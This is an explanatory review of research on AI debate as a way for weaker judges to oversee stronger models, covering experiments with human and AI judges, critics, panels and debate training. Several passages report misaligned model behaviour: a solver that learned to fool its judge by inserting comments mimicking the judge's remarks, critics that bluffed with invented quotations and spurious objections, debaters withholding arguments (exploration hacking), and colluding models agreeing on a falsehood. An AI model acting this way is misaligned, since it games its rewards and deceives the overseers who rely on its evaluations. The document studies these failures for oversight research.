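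The claim about training is the hardest to support. The theory assumes that debaters want only to win, but a trained system may have other aims. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) considers debaters with a hidden objective, such as moving the judge's beliefs towards their own view. A system with such an aim might never try certain winning arguments during training because it doesn't want people to hear them, and training can't reward arguments the system never makes. Buhl and colleagues call this exploration hacking. One of their ideas for detecting it is to keep training the critic against a fixed proposer and see whether the proposer starts to lose. But they have no reliable method yet, and they don't think a developer could currently make a strong safety case based on debate.

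## Does debate between AI systems help weaker judges in practice?

To test debate, researchers ask a judge questions with known answers and count how often she gets them right. They compare her accuracy after a debate with her accuracy without help and her accuracy after consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer and she can question it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that people who use AI are often in the same position as the judge in consultancy, because they have one model's answer and must decide whether to accept it.

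Most of these experiments offer two answers, so a judge who guesses is right half the time. Researchers usually choose the consultant's side at random, which makes consultancy a weak baseline for debate to beat. Suppose the consultant knows the right answer 90 percent of the time. A judge who always trusts the consultant will be right 90 percent of the time if the consultant argues for the answer it thinks is correct, but only 50 percent of the time if its side is random. Some recent studies therefore use a stronger baseline called open consultancy, in which the consultant chooses which answer to argue for.

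### When the debaters can read something the judge can't

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), judges answered questions about science fiction stories they had not read. The debaters, most of them from a university debating team, had the whole story and could show the judge short quotations that the judge knew were genuine. Judges were right 84 percent of the time after a debate and 74 percent after consultancy, and the debates were about a third shorter. In about half of the mistakes after consultancy, the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence. When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, judges did equally well after debate and consultancy.

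According to Carro and colleagues, Akbir Khan and others found in 2024 that debates between stronger language models help judges who can't see the text the debaters see, and help more when the researchers optimise the debaters to be persuasive. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, used weaker language models as judges and a wider range of tasks. When the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate did not reliably beat letting the judge answer without one, and it could lower accuracy if the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model.

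This difference fits the theory of hard evidence, since genuine quotations are hard evidence. A judge who already has the text gains nothing from them. The debaters can help her only by pointing out what she has overlooked or misunderstood, and only if she can tell when they are right.

### People and AI systems as judges

Carro and colleagues relied on their judges knowing less than the debaters about ten scientific and technical topics, such as supersonic aircraft and 3D-printed organs, rather than hiding text from them. For each topic they wrote ten pairs of statements, each with one true and one false. One pair concerned whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only funded research into them and gave up. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each argued for one statement over three rounds, using at most 100 words per round. The judges chose a statement before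 and after the debate.

Of the 92 people who judged a debate about the same statements, 38 (41.3 percent) were right beforehand and 53 (57.6 percent) were right afterwards. Nineteen changed a wrong answer to the right one, and only four did the reverse. Among the 80 people who questioned a consultant, 41 were right beforehand and 39 afterwards, with 16 changing to the right answer and 18 to the wrong one. Yet consultancy raised people's average confidence more than debate did, from 57 to 73 on a scale of 100, compared with 58 to 68 after a debate.

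The rise is less impressive than it looks because the judges in the debate group started below 50 percent, the score expected from guessing. Luck could explain their final score of 53 out of 92. The stronger evidence is that debate changed nearly five times as many answers from wrong to right as from right to wrong. Another 89 people read a debate and then answered a question about a related claim it had not covered. They were right 58 percent of the time, which is also not clearly better than guessing.

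AI judges did not benefit consistently. The table gives results for judges that received no instructions about what to believe.

| AI judge | Protocol | Right before | Right after | More than chance would explain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | debate | 84.9% | 90.4% | yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | debate | 92.9% | 96.0% | no |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | debate | 91.8% | 91.3% | no |
| GPT-4o | debate | 86.4% | 84.9% | no |
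| Claude Sonnet 4 | debate | 85.3% | 79.0% | no |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | consultancy | 84.4% | 76.6% | yes |
| Gemma-3-4B | debate | 72.3% | 47.5% | yes |

Most of these models had probably learned the facts in training, so the debates added little useful information, and the false arguments could lead them to abandon a correct answer. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell so far that it was no better than chance.

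Carro and colleagues also told AI judges to hold a true or a false general view of the topic, so that about half began with the wrong answer. Debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 50 to 60 percent and GPT-4o's from 54 to 61 percent, but left Claude Sonnet 4's almost unchanged. Sonnet judges who started with the true view became slightly more accurate, and those who started with the false view became less accurate. These judges may just have been following the instruction to hold their assigned view, so this test is hard to compare with the one on people.

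### Panels of judges

A panel of judges might make fewer mistakes that a debater can exploit than a single judge would. Carro and colleagues put people who had read the same debate into groups of three and counted their votes. The majority was right 43.1 percent of the time before the debate and 62.5 percent afterwards. With votes weighted by confidence, accuracy was 45.8 percent before the debate and 65.3 percent afterwards.

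Voting did about as well as we would expect if the judges made their mistakes independently. The people available for these groups were right roughly 59 percent of the time after the debate. The majority of three independent judges, each right with probability p, is right with probability 3p² − 2p³, which is 63 percent when p is 0.59. The panels therefore gained because separate mistakes partly cancelled out, as they would in any group of fairly independent judges.

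Discussion did not clearly improve people's accuracy. In groups of two to four people, 63 percent were right after the debate and 62 percent after further discussion. When people discussed with two AI models, their accuracy rose from 54 to 57 percent, a difference chance could explain.

Panels of AI judges, which were again told what to believe, gained little from voting. Panels of Claude Sonnet 4 copies did worse when they had to reach a consensus, falling from 49 to 44 percent. Seven copies did no better than three, since copies tend to make the same errors.

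Mixing models helped when judges discussed the debate. During discussion, accuracy rose from 58 to 64 percent in panels of seven judges drawn from five models, but fell from 51 to 48 percent in panels of seven Sonnets. Much of the difference came from judges in the minority. Sonnets in the minority abandoned their assigned view 17 percent of the time when it was true and 9 percent when it was false. In the mixed panels, the figures were 11 and 28 percent. But the mixed panels were already right 61 percent of the time before they saw the debate, so debate and discussion together raised their accuracy by only 3 points. Their members also had different made-up backgrounds, which may account for some of the benefit.

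### A critic who spots what the judge misses

A debater who must defend a false statement can help the judge only by arguing badly. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, removed this requirement. In their version, one model proposes a solution and argues for it. A second model, the critic, agrees or disagrees and gives its reasons. A weaker model, which also has the problem and the solution, then judges whether the solution is correct. They compared this with open consultancy, in which the first model defends its own solution and there is no critic.

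They used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. They scored each judge by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct solutions and recognising wrong ones, so a judge can't score well by approving everything. They also read samples of the judges' correct verdicts to see how often the judge had worked through the solution itself.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain over consultancy | Judge checks, in consultancy | Judge checks, in debate |
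|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | code | 14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | logic | 14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | logic | 15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | code | 1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | code | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

The gains in the first three rows are too large to be due to chance, though the first falls to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt for the judge. Debate helped mostly by making judges approve fewer wrong solutions. In these three pairings, the share of wrong solutions they approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of right solutions they rejected barely rose. This is valuable if the verdicts are used as training rewards, because a model rewarded for a wrong solution learns to repeat the mistake.

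In all five pairings, the debating model could solve more problems than the judge. Debate helped only when the critic was also better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. In the last two rows it was not, so the judge had nothing to gain by listening to it. The judges in those rows also checked less often once a critic appeared, and tended to summarise the disagreement instead of settling it. Both problems occurred in the same two pairings, so the experiment can't show which of them caused the failures. In a June 2026 update to *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky and colleagues add a set of maths problems and conclude that debate helps once the judge is above a certain level of ability.

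In the successful pairings, the judges' accuracy was within 3 points of the critic's. They were getting a second opinion from a better checker, and the exchange of arguments contributed little. When Elasky and colleagues removed every round after the critic's first statement, accuracy stayed the same. On the programming problems, they also gave the judge two independent consultants, which takes as much computation as a debate. The judge was still less accurate than with debate, so a second advocate for a solution helped less than a critic who tried to find out whether it worked.

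The judge's ability to run through a piece of code or test a rule against the puzzle also matters. The students in Boudreau and McCubbins's experiment likewise chose better when they could read reasons for a maths answer. When the judge can't check the critic's objection, she has to choose which speaker to believe.

### When the judge is far weaker than the debaters

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, tested judges in that position. They used two pairs of strong models, GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4 and GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking, and collected 620 difficult exam questions on which the models in a pair disagreed and exactly one was right. The judges were two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, which answered only about 20 percent of these questions correctly on their own.

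After a five-turn debate, the judges were right 49.2 percent of the time, a large improvement on 20 percent but no better than tossing a coin between the two models' answers. They did better, at 57.0 percent, when each model explained its answer without seeing the other's. In the debates, the judges couldn't follow the dispute well enough to use it, and each round of rebuttal added to their confusion.

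Jiang and colleagues propose that the two models cooperate instead. In each turn, the models look for the point on which their disagreement depends, and either may adopt the other's answer. With this method, judges were right 62.1 percent of the time. The models reached agreement on at least 96 percent of the questions in every set, and GPT-4o-mini, as judge, accepted 605 of the 607 answers they agreed on, so the models effectively decided almost every answer. Judges would have been right 64.6 percent of the time if they had always believed the better model of each pair.

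This method suits experts who want the right answer but make different mistakes. Jiang and colleagues assume that the models follow their instructions honestly. If both models had the same hidden aim, they could agree on a falsehood and the judge would accept it, much as the minister overspends when two advisers write the same inflated figure. With the first pair of models, only the weakest judges benefited from cooperation, while stronger ones did about 3 points better with debate.

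Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how oversight changes as the difference in ability between judge and debater grows. They measured general ability with Elo, the chess rating system, in which a player with a 400-point lead should win about ten times as often as they lose. They had many pairs of models play judge and debater, fitted lines to the results and extrapolated those lines.

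For a difference of 400 points, the estimated chance of success was 51.7 percent for debate and between 9 and 14 percent for three other oversight games, such as finding a flaw deliberately hidden in a program. Debate's figure is much higher only because a judge who guesses is right half the time, while guessing almost never wins the other games, so debate gives the judge almost no help at that gap. The estimate is also fairly generous, since oversight can proceed in steps, with each model checking a slightly stronger one.

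Their results on debaters are more encouraging. On a set of questions about common misconceptions, more capable debaters were no better at convincing judges of a false answer, presumably because their opponents were more capable too. More capable judges were right more often. Improving the judge therefore seems to help, even when the debaters are improving too.

### Training models to win debates

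The AI debaters described so far were finished models that followed instructions. Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train models, so its success depends on whether the trained model gives correct answers. The judge's accuracy matters because her verdicts are the reward. In early attempts, training the debaters did not make judges noticeably more accurate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported the first success.

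*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* tests how debate training affects a model's answers. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, an AI judge's verdicts supply the rewards. A model trained this way may learn to exploit the judge's errors instead of doing the task better, which researchers call reward hacking. A Google DeepMind team trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition maths problems. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a weaker model that was not updated during training and had no access to the correct answers.

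In the debate version, one model learned two roles. As solver it wrote a solution, and as critic it argued that the solution was wrong. The judge then voted eight times. If six votes were for the solver, the solver's reward was 0.75 and the critic's was 0.25. The ordinary version had no critic.

Without a critic, the model soon learned to fool the judge. It added comments to its solutions that were made to look like the judge's remarks, and by 30 percent of the way through training it did so about 90 percent of the time. The judge's explanations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial. The model's rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge remained reliable for much longer and the model stayed accurate.

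Accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent with debate and 72.6 percent without it. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3 percent, so debate closed about 45 percent of the gap between training without debate and training on the correct answers. The gain of two percentage points is small. It matters more that accuracy with debate lasted, because a developer who doesn't know the right answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

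The team also told the solver to give wrong answers on purpose. Training overcame this instruction, and accuracy reached about the same peak as before. This is a mild test, because a model told to mislead may stop once misleading no longer earns reward, while a model with a hidden aim of its own might continue.

### Critics who learn to fool the judge

The critic in this experiment gained whenever the judge rejected a solution, even a correct one, and it learned to behave like an extremist. Early in training it often admitted that a solution was correct, but later it rarely did, even when instructed to be honest. It found real gaps in the reasoning but also quibbled about the wording of the problem.

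In preliminary runs, the critic's statements grew longer until it won almost every debate, because long criticisms impressed the judge. The team stopped this by penalising criticisms above a limit of 50 to 150 words. The limit also prevents an honest critic from explaining a subtle error properly.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* contrasts these results with a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026). Their solver's answers to maths problems also became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections and the judge's verdicts got worse. Wells and colleagues used easier problems, most of which their model could already solve, and limited how long it could reason. The solver can still improve in such a contest if the judge is somewhat more likely to accept a correct solution than a wrong one, but the resulting model has also practised making false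 accusations convincing.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed the prover-estimator protocol to stop dishonest debaters from hiding a flaw. Guan and Hou tested it with reinforcement learning in *When Debate Fails* and report misaligned incentives, even though they set the rewards to match the theory.

Letting the solver reply can limit the harm from a critic's false objections. The DeepMind team weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and allowing it fewer than 50 words. The critic then bluffed, inventing quotations and claiming that the solver had misread the question. When the solver could reply, the judge became more reliable, and the solver's accuracy came close to its level with the stronger judge. Elasky and colleagues found no benefit from such replies, but their critics had not been trained to win. Those critics seldom made up objections, and their usual mistake was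 to approve a wrong solution, so a reply had less to correct.

The DeepMind team also tested whether the critic's own ability was limiting it. They gave it the correct answers during training and rewarded it for judging solutions accurately, which it learned to do well. They then rewarded it for persuading the judge of the truth, including when the solution was right. It improved slowly at this, perhaps because the judge was stubborn or inconsistent. This suggests that a critic can know where a mistake is and still fail to convince a weaker judge of it.

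### Does the critic need training at all?

If training teaches the critic to exploit the judge, a developer might prefer to leave the critic as it is. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, tested this option without training any models. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 criticisms of each solution. The researchers then imitated training by drawing random samples of the solutions and selecting those that a weaker judge rated highest. They could imitate training the critic in the same way, by selecting the criticisms that most lowered the judge's rating.

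Without a critic, selecting more strongly for the judge's approval made the chosen programs less likely to work. Adding an ordinary critic removed this effect on programming problems and reduced it on formal proofs. Also selecting the most effective criticisms made almost no further difference. Letting the solver reply raised accuracy on the programming problems and on a set of logic puzzles, but lowered it on the proofs.

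In the DeepMind team's preliminary runs, by contrast, a critic that did not learn alongside the solver was no better than no critic. Both findings may be right. Selection can only pick from solutions that the model already tends to write, and few of those will fool a competent critic. Over thousands of training steps, however, a solver can learn what an unchanging critic overlooks. Arcadia Alignment's main results also rest on just 28 questions, and the judge had to answer immediately without reasoning, so the experiment could have missed a small benefit from a better critic.

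These training experiments used maths, programs and puzzles because researchers need an answer key to measure reward hacking. Developers want debate mainly for work that has no answer key, such as open-ended research or summaries of very long documents. In maths, a judge who doubts a criticism can redo the disputed step. If two models disagree about whether a research plan is promising, the judge may have no such step to check, and persuasive but unsound arguments will be harder to recognise.
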